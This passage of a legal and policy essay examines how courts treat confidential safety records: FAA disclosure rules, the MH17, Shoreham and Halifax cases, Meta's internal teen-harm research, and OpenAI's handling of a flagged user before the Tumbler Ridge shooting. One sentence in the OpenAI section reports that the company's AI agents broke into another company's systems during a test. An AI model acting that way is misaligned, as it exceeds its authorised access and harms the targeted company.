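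Discovery lets people outside the airline check its conduct. If one of the cracked aircraft had crashed, the victims' families could have asked Southwest for its disclosure and the internal messages about it. Under the Lexington ruling, they would have had a good chance of getting them. Under the Cali approach, if a judge extended it to company disclosures, the families would first have had to show a particular need for documents that few people knew about. Discovery is available only after someone has been hurt, so it could not have stopped the 1,451 flights.

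Congress tightened the programme in 2012. The U.S. Code notes list the changes:

- Inspectors must verify that an airline is putting in place a comprehensive solution to the causes of the violation.
- Before approving a final report, they must confirm that no inspector had already found a violation with the same root causes and that the airline had not already disclosed one.
- A supervisor must review and approve each disclosure after the inspector's first review.

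The second requirement stops an airline from repeatedly disclosing the same failure. It may also discourage honest reporting, because an airline whose first repair did not work has less to gain from admitting it. The supervisor's review would probably not have helped at Southwest, where the official who accepted the disclosure was himself a supervisor. Separate rules from the same period addressed the personal ties by barring an airline, for two years, from using a former FAA inspector who had overseen it as its representative before the agency.

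Congress also ordered the Inspector General to study whether the FAA reviewed disclosures thoroughly, prevented abuse and checked that corrective action worked. The Inspector General concluded in 2014 that the FAA still needed to improve its oversight of the programme.

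## Press, police and plaintiffs seeking protected records

The American judges in the Cali and Lexington litigation disagreed about whether airline reports deserved any special protection in court. In three more recent cases, the law already protected the records, and judges had to decide how strong that protection was. A Dutch broadcaster wanted reports about the airspace where a missile destroyed Flight MH17. An English police force wanted material from the investigation of a fatal air show crash, and the parties to a Canadian class action wanted a cockpit recording.

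Only the Dutch case concerns the kind of safety report that Annex 19 covers. The English and Canadian cases concern accident investigation records, which come under Annex 13. The judges in those two cases applied a balancing test similar to exception (b) of Appendix 3, which lets an authority release a report if justice requires it and the benefits outweigh the harm to the future supply of safety information. ICAO's collection of decisions on the exceptions was still empty in April 2026, so the English and Canadian cases are some of the best available evidence of how a court would apply exception (b).

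### A broadcaster and the MH17 reports

Flight MH17 left Amsterdam on 17 July 2014 with 298 people on board and crashed in eastern Ukraine. Journalists at RTL Nieuws wanted to know what reports about Ukrainian airspace the Netherlands had received before the disaster, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't can keep info on run-up to MH17 disaster confidential*. Those reports might have shown whether officials had any warning.

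In January 2018 two RTL companies used the Dutch right-to-know law to request documents including the 2014 reports relating to Ukraine in ECCAIRS, the software that EU countries use to store occurrence reports. The infrastructure minister found three such reports in the Dutch database and refused to release them. He did not check whether other countries had stored more. RTL lost in the district court and appealed to the Council of State, which asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on occurrence reporting.

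RTL argued that the regulation's requirement of "appropriate confidentiality" left room for some disclosure. Even if it did not, RTL said, freedom of expression required an exception for the media on a matter of such public importance.

In *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments. It held that "appropriate" describes the steps a state takes to keep information confidential, not the degree of confidentiality required. The duty covers everything that aviation authorities collect or hold about an occurrence under the regulation, including their own analysis. Neither the public nor the media has a right to any of it, and a state may keep all of it secret without exception.

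The court then had to reconcile this with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information. Under the Charter, a limit on that freedom must have a clear basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The judges readily found a clear legal basis. They accepted that the regulation keeps journalists from the records however much the public might want to know, but thought it left the essence of the right intact because journalists could still look for the same information elsewhere.

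On necessity, the judges said confidentiality can help a regulator keep the trust of people who must give it information. They cited their own earlier rulings on financial supervision and public procurement, but no evidence about aviation reporting.

They found the secrecy proportionate largely because the authorities can still choose to publish. Countries may release anonymized reports of individual occurrences. A court or other competent authority may order disclosure of some accident investigation records. Investigators may inform victims' families and must publish a final report.

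The judges therefore weighed secrecy against press freedom only once, for the regulation as a whole. No one had to assess how much harm releasing three old reports would do, or what the public would learn from them. This is good for people who file safety reports, because a pilot in the EU does not have to guess how a judge might respond to a newspaper's future request. But it leaves the decision to publish with the authorities, and RTL was trying to find out what the authorities had known. A minister who had ignored a warning could lawfully decline to publish it. The court's suggestion that journalists look elsewhere is of limited help, because the best evidence of what a government received is in its own files.

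Dutch journalists lost another MH17 case in April 2026. Two broadcasters and a newspaper had sought minutes of ministerial meetings and internal cabinet reports from the days after the crash, according to Dutch News' *Government can keep MH17 cabinet papers secret, court rules* (2026). In *Nederlandse Omroep Stichting and Others v. the Netherlands* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights noted that the government had eventually disclosed a considerable portion of what the journalists wanted, and that Dutch courts had effectively reviewed its refusal to disclose the rest. The journalists therefore got a closer review of the decision to withhold cabinet papers than EU law gives them when an occurrence report is withheld.

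### The police and the Shoreham crash

On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during a stunt at the Shoreham air show in southern England. Eleven people died, and the pilot, Andrew Hill, was injured. Sussex Police opened a criminal investigation and took about 330 statements. They also wanted material held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the government body that investigates crashes to prevent future ones.

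Only the High Court could order the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) to hand over protected records. The court's decision in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016) appears to be the first in England and Wales on a request for such records. Under the British regulations, the court could order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweighed any "adverse domestic and international impact" on the current investigation or future ones. Exception (b) in Annex 19 describes the harm in the same words, but it concerns the future supply of safety data and also requires a finding that the release is necessary for justice.

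The transport secretary, whose department includes the AAIB, left the decision to the court but warned that disclosure would harm future investigations. The British Airline Pilots Association opposed the request, arguing that the police should first have to meet the ordinary legal conditions for obtaining confidential evidence. Mr Justice Singh, who wrote the judgment, rejected this requirement because the aviation rules have their own test. But he agreed that the court should weigh fairness and privacy, which those conditions protect.

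Singh had to devise a procedure as he went along. He heard the general arguments in public and then excluded everyone except the police and the transport secretary, partly to avoid prejudicing a future trial. For the last part he excluded the police as well.

#### What Hill told investigators

Singh thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release what a witness had told the AAIB. One reason was that people would answer investigators less candidly if the police might later read their answers. The other was that giving the answers to the police would be unfair to a suspect, who would lose the protection of the caution that police give before an interview. The AAIB can compel a witness to answer, and it had no clear practice of giving that caution.

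The police also had an obvious alternative, which was to interview Hill themselves. Singh understood that they had already done so.

#### The film from the cockpit

The aircraft had no flight recorder but carried two cockpit cameras. A witness for the pilots' association predicted that pilots would be less inclined to carry cameras if the police could obtain the footage, and that they might hold back in what they said and did in an emergency.

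Singh did not believe this in Hill's case. The cameras were there for leisure and private commercial reasons, apparently including a planned broadcast, and he thought other pilots would keep fitting cameras for similar reasons whatever the police could obtain. The footage also had significant potential value to the police because it showed the flight as it happened. He ordered its release.

A witness makes a statement because an investigator asks for it, so releasing the statement can affect how the next witness answers. Hill's film would have existed without an investigation. Singh stressed that the cameras were voluntary. That alone could have counted against release, because a pilot can remove a camera but not a compulsory recorder. The motive for fitting the cameras seems to have been decisive. An airline that installed them only to study its crews' mistakes would have a much better argument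 for keeping the film from the police.

#### Tests, conditions and what happened next

The police had also asked for technical work done after the crash. During the hearing they dropped their requests for speed calculations and a laboratory report, and Singh approved, because they could investigate these matters themselves. The AAIB was also going to publish the relevant reports with the names removed. Singh refused to release reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition, for reasons he gave only in a confidential annex.

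The order allowed the police to share the film with their experts, prosecutors, and any defendant and their defence team. The police had to return it when the criminal proceedings ended. The jury watched the footage in open court and acquitted Hill in March 2019. According to a later High Court judgment, the police returned the film but kept copies, and the chief constable accepted that this was a serious breach of the order. Authoritative safeguards such as these conditions therefore work only if the people who receive the records comply with them.

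The coroner investigating the eleven deaths then wanted to use the protected material. UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation* reports a 2022 ruling against this, even though the criminal court had already used the material in public. The ruling fits ICAO's view that a record keeps its protection after it becomes known. But keeping the film from the coroner seems unlikely to reassure pilots much, since a jury had already watched it.

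### The Halifax cockpit recording

On 29 March 2015, an Air Canada flight from Toronto hit the ground about 740 feet short of the runway while trying to land at Halifax in a snowstorm. Twenty-five people went to hospital. Some passengers brought a class action for negligence against the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport and others.

The Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigated the accident, had the only copy of the cockpit voice recording. Airbus, one of the defendants, asked the court to order its release, since evidence about the pilots' decisions might show that they were to blame rather than Airbus. The passengers joined the request. The Board, Air Canada and the pilots opposed it.

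#### Who decides

Canadian law makes cockpit recordings privileged, but a court or coroner that receives a request for one can order its release if it finds that the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. Before deciding, the court or coroner must listen to the recording in private and give the Transportation Safety Board a reasonable chance to comment.

The Board also wanted to discuss the recording's contents with the judge without the public or the other parties present. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven judges to two, that it had no right to do so (*Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne*, 2022). The court said the Board should normally argue in open court, but a judge who needs its help may hear it privately after notifying the other parties. Jamie Thornback, a lawyer for one of the plaintiffs, described this option as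 new (*In ruling on disclosure of airplane cockpit voice recordings*, Canadian Lawyer).

#### What the judge must weigh

Justice Nicholas Kasirer wrote for the majority that the recording stays secret unless the party requesting it can justify its release. A judge hearing such a request considers how relevant the recording is, how much it would help prove the facts in dispute and whether a fair trial requires it. The judge weighs these factors against the effects of release on pilots' privacy and aviation safety.

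A recording of the crew's last minutes before a crash will nearly always be relevant, so the evidence it contains must also be unavailable elsewhere. The judge has to consider how much the gaps in the other evidence matter to the dispute and whether there is another way to fill them, such as by letting the pilots refresh their memories from the Board's report.

Airbus had to show what was missing without having heard the recording, so it used a chart to compare the pilots' answers in pre-trial questioning with the Board's published report. The captain in particular could not remember many details that the report described. The report was not admissible as evidence, but it drew partly on the recording and so gave a good idea of what the recording contained.

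This was a neat solution to a problem that Judge Marcus raised in the Cali case, where the plaintiffs had to explain why they needed reports they had never seen. But it works only if a public body has already published a detailed account, and someone seeking an airline's internal safety reports will seldom have one.

#### The decision and the dissent

Patrick Duncan, the judge who first heard the request, had explained his reasons in the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia's *Carroll-Byrne v. Air Canada* (2019). He accepted that other sources could answer some of the questions the pilots could not, but concluded that only the recording could fill the important gaps. He ordered its release for use in this case alone, and allowed the parties to show it only to their lawyers, experts, consultants and insurers. By statute, nobody could use it in disciplinary proceedings against the pilots.

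The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order. The majority did not repeat the weighing, because the law gave that task to Duncan and he had applied the right test. But it rejected his view that class actions deserve extra weight because they encourage companies to change their behaviour. If that counted, the privilege would be weaker whenever an accident injured enough people to support a class action.

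The two dissenting judges agreed with most of the majority's account of the test but thought Duncan had applied a looser one. They objected that he had never identified which questions only the recording could answer, and that he had twice stressed the value of complete information. These are fair criticisms, because a court that wants a complete picture will always want the recording. Their further objection, that he had ignored safety, is less convincing, since he heard evidence about safety from both sides and explained why he did not think release would harm it.

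The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, deplored the decision. It pointed out that the sole purpose of an accident investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

### How judges assess the claim that release deters reporting

Duncan had more evidence on deterrence than the other courts. The Board's chief operating officer told him that disclosure would damage its work. Daniel Cadieux, a safety official at the Air Canada pilots' association, said pilots would become increasingly careful about what they said in the cockpit and less willing to speak openly to investigators.

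The other side relied on experience in the United States, where the accident investigation agency, the NTSB, must publish the relevant parts of cockpit transcripts. Thomas Haueter, an American safety consultant, reported that in over 50 years the NTSB had found no evidence that disclosure harmed safety, made witnesses less cooperative or changed how pilots talked. Air Canada's crews fly to the United States, where the American rules apply if the NTSB investigates an accident, and nobody showed that they spoke less freely on those flights.

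This is useful evidence because the same pilots work under two different rules, but it would be stronger if someone had compared what they say on the two kinds of flight. Haueter was an expert for the side that wanted the recording, and the NTSB's failure to find an effect means less if it never looked for one systematically.

Duncan also relied heavily on an earlier Ontario ruling about an Air France accident. Strathy, the judge in that case, called the deterrent effect "nothing more than speculation". He could not imagine pilots endangering their own lives by holding back critical information because of a lawsuit that might follow an accident. Singh had considered the same litigation in the Shoreham case and found that it did not help with the test he had to apply.

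Strathy's argument is persuasive for cockpit conversation but does not carry over well to safety reports. Two pilots landing in a snowstorm have to talk to each other because silence could kill them, but a pilot who decides the next morning not to report a mistake is in no danger. Hill's statements to the AAIB are a closer comparison, and Singh considered the deterrent effect on such statements "serious and obvious". The effect should be even greater for voluntary reports, because nobody can compel people to write them. Singh's point about fairness, however, applies less to someone who chose to report.

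The courts also differed in how much proof they required. Singh concluded without figures that releasing statements would make witnesses less candid, and the EU judges treated the need for trust as a sufficient reason for secrecy. Duncan wanted objective evidence. Canadian law puts the burden of proof on whoever requests a recording, but he in effect expected the Board to prove that disclosure would make people less candid. Direct proof is nearly impossible because the harm consists of what people will not say in future, so whoever has to provide it will usually lose. A legislature that wants protection to hold up in court would therefore do better to settle in the statute whether disclosure deters people from speaking than to leave each custodian to prove it.

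The English and Canadian courts both based their decisions partly on what other evidence was available. Hill's statements stayed protected because the police could question him themselves, but they could not recreate his flight. The Halifax pilots had forgotten too much for their testimony to replace the recording. Considering other evidence is a reasonable way to limit disclosure after an accident, because accidents usually leave wreckage, witnesses and data.

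Applying the same reasoning to voluntary reports under exception (b) could expose the reports that a frightened person can most safely decide not to write. If radar also recorded a pilot's mistake, a court can use the radar data and leave the pilot's report alone. But if nobody else noticed, as with the controller who blacked out alone at work, the report is the only evidence and easily passes the test of necessity. To protect it, a judge would have to give extra weight to the risk of deterring such reports because no other record exists, which none of these courts had to consider.

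## Meta's internal research on harm to its users

Airlines and accident investigators have warned judges that disclosure makes people less candid, but they rarely had records of this happening. Lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have produced such records. In internal messages, company researchers describe lawyers' advice to cut or redesign studies of teenagers because opponents could use the results against Meta. The company denies that it destroyed or concealed any findings.

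### From the leak to the Senate

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories about internal Meta documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, had copied before leaving. One slide from 2019 stated that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues in the research, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

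Four years later, current and former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's response to the leak. The Washington Post reported that about six weeks after the leak, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children. Researchers could involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications, and could describe their findings more vaguely, avoiding words such as "illegal".

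Two of the former employees, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied users of Meta's virtual reality products. On 9 September 2025 they told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children. Sattizahn said his team had learned of sexual demands on underage users in Germany and that Meta had ordered the evidence erased. Meta said privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It called the wider allegations a false narrative built on a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

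That number makes it hard to argue that Meta stopped studying the subject. But it doesn't show how many studies lawyers turned down or how freely researchers could write up the ones they finished.

### The District of Columbia ruling

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over documents in discovery and later took back four of them, saying they contained legal advice. In its *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled in October 2025 that Meta had to return them.

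The District argued that Meta had given up the privilege through its public statements. In October 2021, Meta's head of global affairs denied that the company commissions research and then hides it. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected the District's argument because the denial revealed no legal advice and Meta did not issue it to gain an advantage in litigation. A company can therefore tell the public that it doesn't hide research and still keep its lawyers' advice about that research confidential.

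The District won on the crime-fraud exception. Clients can normally speak to a lawyer in confidence even about their own past wrongdoing, partly so that the lawyer can talk them out of worse. The exception removes the privilege when a client seeks advice to commit a crime or fraud and then misuses that advice. In the District, the opponent needs to show only probable cause, which means enough for a reasonable person to believe this happened. The courts there also extend the exception to other misconduct that undermines the legal process.

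Williams privately read the four documents, which dated from November 2022 to July 2023, after many of the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health had been combined in a federal court in California. She wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to reduce the company's potential liability. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as Engadget reported in *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

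In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of using "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages, according to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026). Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, then supported Meta's request for a higher court to step in. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), they objected that almost any advice on reducing legal risk could "obfuscate" liability. Lawyers routinely tell employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion or write "this is negligence" in their notes. The groups argued that if such advice might lose its protection, managers would hesitate to ask for it and might censor themselves instead.

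This is a reasonable objection to the word "obfuscate", but less so to the advice Williams described. A report becomes more accurate when a researcher separates measurements from opinions, but removing evidence that the company knew teenagers were vulnerable, because a government might use it, makes the report less informative for every reader.

The District's appeals court rejected Meta's request in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) summarizes the court's reason as the lack of a "clear and indisputable error". That standard is hard to meet, so the decision did not establish that Williams was right.

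### The same messages in California

Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, examined the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) sets out Kang's reasoning. He agreed that advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence would lose its protection, but he did not find that this had happened. Much of the dispute concerned a study called MYST.

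| Documents | How Williams described them | What Kang found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability | Researchers discussed changes to the MYST proposal that they ultimately did not make |
| 3 | Efforts by lawyers to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | Lawyers discussed redesigning MYST, but the redacted messages did not mention altering evidence |
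| 4 | Legal advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested several edits, and the slides changed over time |

Kang could rule this way because Meta confirmed that it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice. He ordered Meta to produce them so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. He warned that his ruling would lose its basis if the old versions turned out not to exist.

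He also had sworn statements from the employees involved, which Meta had submitted and Williams had declined to consider. Meta said its lawyers had never advised the employees to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions". The legal standards also differed, because federal courts in California require the party attacking the privilege to show that wrongdoing was more likely than not.

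A Los Angeles state court sided with Meta three days after Kang. It held that advice about what to research next, how to characterize the research and whether to publish it stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The plaintiffs could still tell a jury about the research itself and point out that Meta had not published it.

These rulings protect the evidence better than they protect the research process. If a lawyer persuades a team not to ask teenagers a certain question, a plaintiff has no answers to recover. The edits to the presentation may also have mattered more inside Meta than in court. A plaintiff will now receive both versions of the slides, but Meta's executives, the intended audience, would normally have seen only the last one.

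In August 2026 another federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made this kind of advice harder to keep secret. Meta wanted to stop Sattizahn from testifying that its lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. She refused a blanket ban because she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which is not privileged, the Daily Journal reported in *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She said a witness could describe what a report had contained before a lawyer changed it, even where a message was privileged. But she doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram.

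A company that involves lawyers in its safety research therefore can't be sure their comments will stay confidential. It may still find involving them worthwhile, because one court might keep the comments confidential even if another doesn't.

### How the research was used in 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty over harm to children (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta filed a notice of appeal in that case in July (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

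The federal trial in Oakland, California, began in August and depended more directly on what Meta had known. Four states, acting for a group of 29, alleged that the company had designed its apps to addict children and concealed the risks. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states relied heavily on internal research and communications obtained through discovery.

Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* describes two ways the states used this material. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a contractor, testified that internal research showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company disclosed. The states also confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about his public promotion of the "Take a Break" feature, which 1.8% of teenagers used, according to an internal document.

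The second example is more damaging because the company's figure measured the feature it was advertising. Béjar's comparison is harder to interpret because a teenager can have a harmful experience with a post that doesn't break Meta's rules. A survey of experiences may therefore give a higher rate than a count of prohibited posts, even if both are done honestly.

Meta denied the states' allegations. It settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, so the jury never decided whether the company had hidden what it knew. The judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Scientific American reports that Meta will pay roughly $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps. NPR's *Meta, states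 agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta's chief legal officer called the agreement groundbreaking.

Thousands of claims by individuals and school districts remained. In October Meta settled with two teenagers whose cases were about to go to trial in Los Angeles, leaving Snap as the only defendant. A Meta spokesperson told The Korea Times that the company would continue to defend itself and stood by its record (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026).

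### Did exposure teach Meta to study less?

This reading is better documented than most claims about deterrence. The reported change in the research rules came soon after the leak, and the messages about removing and blocking research came soon after the federal lawsuits were combined. Williams found that the lawyers gave their advice because of potential liability. Dutch air traffic controllers also reported less after a prosecution, but outsiders had to infer their reasons.

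The evidence that the wording and design of studies changed is much stronger than the evidence that the amount of research fell. MYST survived in seven versions, Meta dropped at least one of the changes its researchers had discussed, and it says it approved many other studies. A much better test of whether research fell would be to count the studies of teenagers that staff proposed, and those that managers approved, in each year before and after 2021.

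A pilot may also keep quiet about her own mistake, whereas Meta's researchers seem to have been willing to record what they found, and the pressure to hold back came from the company's lawyers. Protecting the researchers from discipline would not have removed the company's reason to restrain them. Limiting the use of their findings in lawsuits might have, although Meta would still have had to worry about bad publicity after another leak.

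### What would have stayed hidden?

Before the leak, Meta's researchers could write candidly to the company's top executives. In April 2019, according to the Washington State Attorney General's office, the head of research emailed chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to propose spending on users' well-being. The email cited growing evidence that Facebook's average net effect on well-being was "slightly negative". Meta's leaders declined to fund the proposal.

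This is a problem for the argument that findings should be protected so that they reach the people who assess risk, because the warning did reach those people and they turned down the proposal. Later product changes followed years of public pressure and litigation in which Meta's own records were central. The settlement also gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and lets the auditor communicate directly with the attorneys general. The public had neither when Haugen copied her documents.

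A rule like Appendix 3 would not necessarily have kept the research out of court. The states could have argued that the research pointed to wilful misconduct, or that justice required its release because nothing else could prove what Meta knew. But they would have needed some facts to start with, and many of those came from the kind of leak that Appendix 3 requires governments to prevent. Aviation's protections are also designed for an industry in which a regulator oversees each company's safety management. If Meta had received the same protection without that oversight, its executives could have been the only people able to act on the research.

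The evidence on what victims and the public would lose therefore favors the second reading, while good evidence that legal exposure can distort research supports the first. Both effects can occur in the same company. Haugen's leak helped expose the harm, and the changes that reportedly followed made it harder for researchers to write down later findings plainly.

### Product harm and misuse by outsiders

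Meta studied whether its own products hurt teenagers who used them as intended. An AI developer has less reason to avoid writing down a finding about misuse than a finding like Meta's, because misuse is mainly someone else's wrongdoing. But the record may still be evidence that the developer's safeguards failed or that it ignored a warning.

Meta's investigation of misuse by app developers is a closer comparison. After it emerged in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data through an app, Facebook hired outside lawyers to look for similar misuse. The Massachusetts attorney general demanded the results. Facebook (2021) argued that the investigation was confidential because its lawyers had designed it to provide legal advice and prepare for litigation. The state's highest court sent the dispute back to a lower court to separate the lawyers' opinions,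 which Facebook could withhold, from factual findings that the attorney general needed.

Meta's public statements about that investigation later exposed it to liability. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about the investigation, according to Salvatore (2026), in *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The next month a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, and the company said it would appeal.

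## OpenAI's internal findings in lawsuits and public disputes

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces lawsuits over two kinds of internal finding that differ from Meta's research on teenagers. In June 2025, its staff reviewed a user who had written about gun violence and decided not to tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. California has sued over the break-in, relying partly on findings that OpenAI chose to publish.

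### A banned account in British Columbia

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town of about 2,400 people, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at her former school before taking her own life.

OpenAI had banned the school shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. Its abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the user had described gun violence over several days. An automated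 system passed the posts to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police before management decided against it. The threshold for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI said it avoided over-enforcement because it can be distressing, for example, to have the police turn up. This is a fair reason for a high threshold. Many people who describe shootings to a chatbot are presumably writing fiction or venting, and reporting them all would send police to many harmless people. The word "imminent" is harder to defend because it excludes someone who may act months later.

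OpenAI did much of what an airline should do with a near-miss report. It found the hazard, assessed it and banned the user as a control. The ban failed because she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

### How the decision became public

The government of British Columbia says it had a planned meeting with OpenAI the day after the shooting, and that the company did not mention its concerns about the attacker's conversations. A day later, OpenAI asked the province for contact details for the RCMP. The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's internal debate later that month.

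By 26 February, OpenAI had said that it had already changed its policy and that under the new version it would have sent the shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It promised the Canadian government further steps. In an April statement to Engadget, it listed improvements in assessing and escalating possible threats and in detecting banned users who return (*Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

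Victims' families began suing in April, and teachers, students and a principal followed on 2 September. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September in federal court in San Francisco. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting.

The plaintiffs allege more than OpenAI has confirmed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), they claim that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it. They also say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges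 that Altman was among those who overruled the staff, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The province is therefore relying on what employees told a newspaper for a central point, much as the states that sued Meta started from a leak.

British Columbia also uses documents that OpenAI publishes. The province criticizes the Model Spec, the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, for advising ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". It also cites the privacy policy in force in June 2025, which let OpenAI give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require OpenAI to call anyone, but it makes it hard for the company to argue that users' privacy prevented a call.

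The conversations are not public. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that OpenAI gave them to the RCMP after the shooting but refused to share them with the province. The province wants a court to order their release. Outsiders cannot judge whether the staff who allegedly wanted to call the police had the better argument until they can read the conversations.

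### What plaintiffs must prove about knowledge

British Columbia brings eight claims, including negligence and aiding and abetting. To win a negligence case in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm as a result. The duty is often difficult to prove, because people do not ordinarily have to protect strangers from someone else's crime.

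One exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they conclude, or should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger. A chatbot developer is not a therapist and has vastly more users than a therapist has patients, but it looks more like a therapist once it has reviewed a particular person's conversations and judged them dangerous enough for a ban.

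A recorded finding can therefore help a plaintiff in two ways. It is evidence that the danger was foreseeable, which supports the argument that the developer had a duty to act. It also records who knew, when they knew, what they recommended and what the company did instead, which is most of what the plaintiff needs to prove a breach.

A better safety process can produce stronger evidence against the developer that runs it. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous customers. At the first, an analyst reads the conversations and writes, "I think we should call the police," but a manager disagrees. The second has no review team. If both customers kill someone, the people suing the first developer can show the jury the analyst's memo, while those suing the second have to argue that a reasonable developer would have reviewed the conversations. They may well succeed, since negligence covers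 what a company should have known, but their case is harder to make.

Some claims, such as aiding and abetting, depend even more on actual knowledge, because they generally require that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning the shooting and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. A flag for violent content in June 2025 shows less than that, because someone can judge a user dangerous without knowing of any plan.

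The province also wants punitive damages. Under California's Civil Code, a company generally has to pay these only if an officer, director or managing agent committed or approved the misconduct. If California law applies, this claim would depend heavily on whether leaders vetoed the referral or less senior staff decided against it. The rule also gives a company a reason to keep written warnings away from its executives, who are best placed to act on them.

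Even if the plaintiffs prove what OpenAI knew, they have to show that a referral would have made a difference. British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Eight months passed between the flag and the attack, so the province has to persuade a court that police action in June would still have had an effect in February.

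#### A flag that a reviewer reversed

Jane Doe, the pseudonymous plaintiff in an April 2026 California case, has a stronger argument about foreseeability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints her allegations. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. A human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake and restored the account. His chat logs named people he was stalking, including Doe. She reported him to OpenAI in November, and the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026.

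The logs allegedly identified the potential victims, as the patient's statements did in *Tarasoff*, whereas nobody has reported that the Tumbler Ridge conversations named a target. Doe also told OpenAI about the danger herself. A developer can avoid some knowledge by not monitoring its users, but this offers only partial protection because victims can still write to it.

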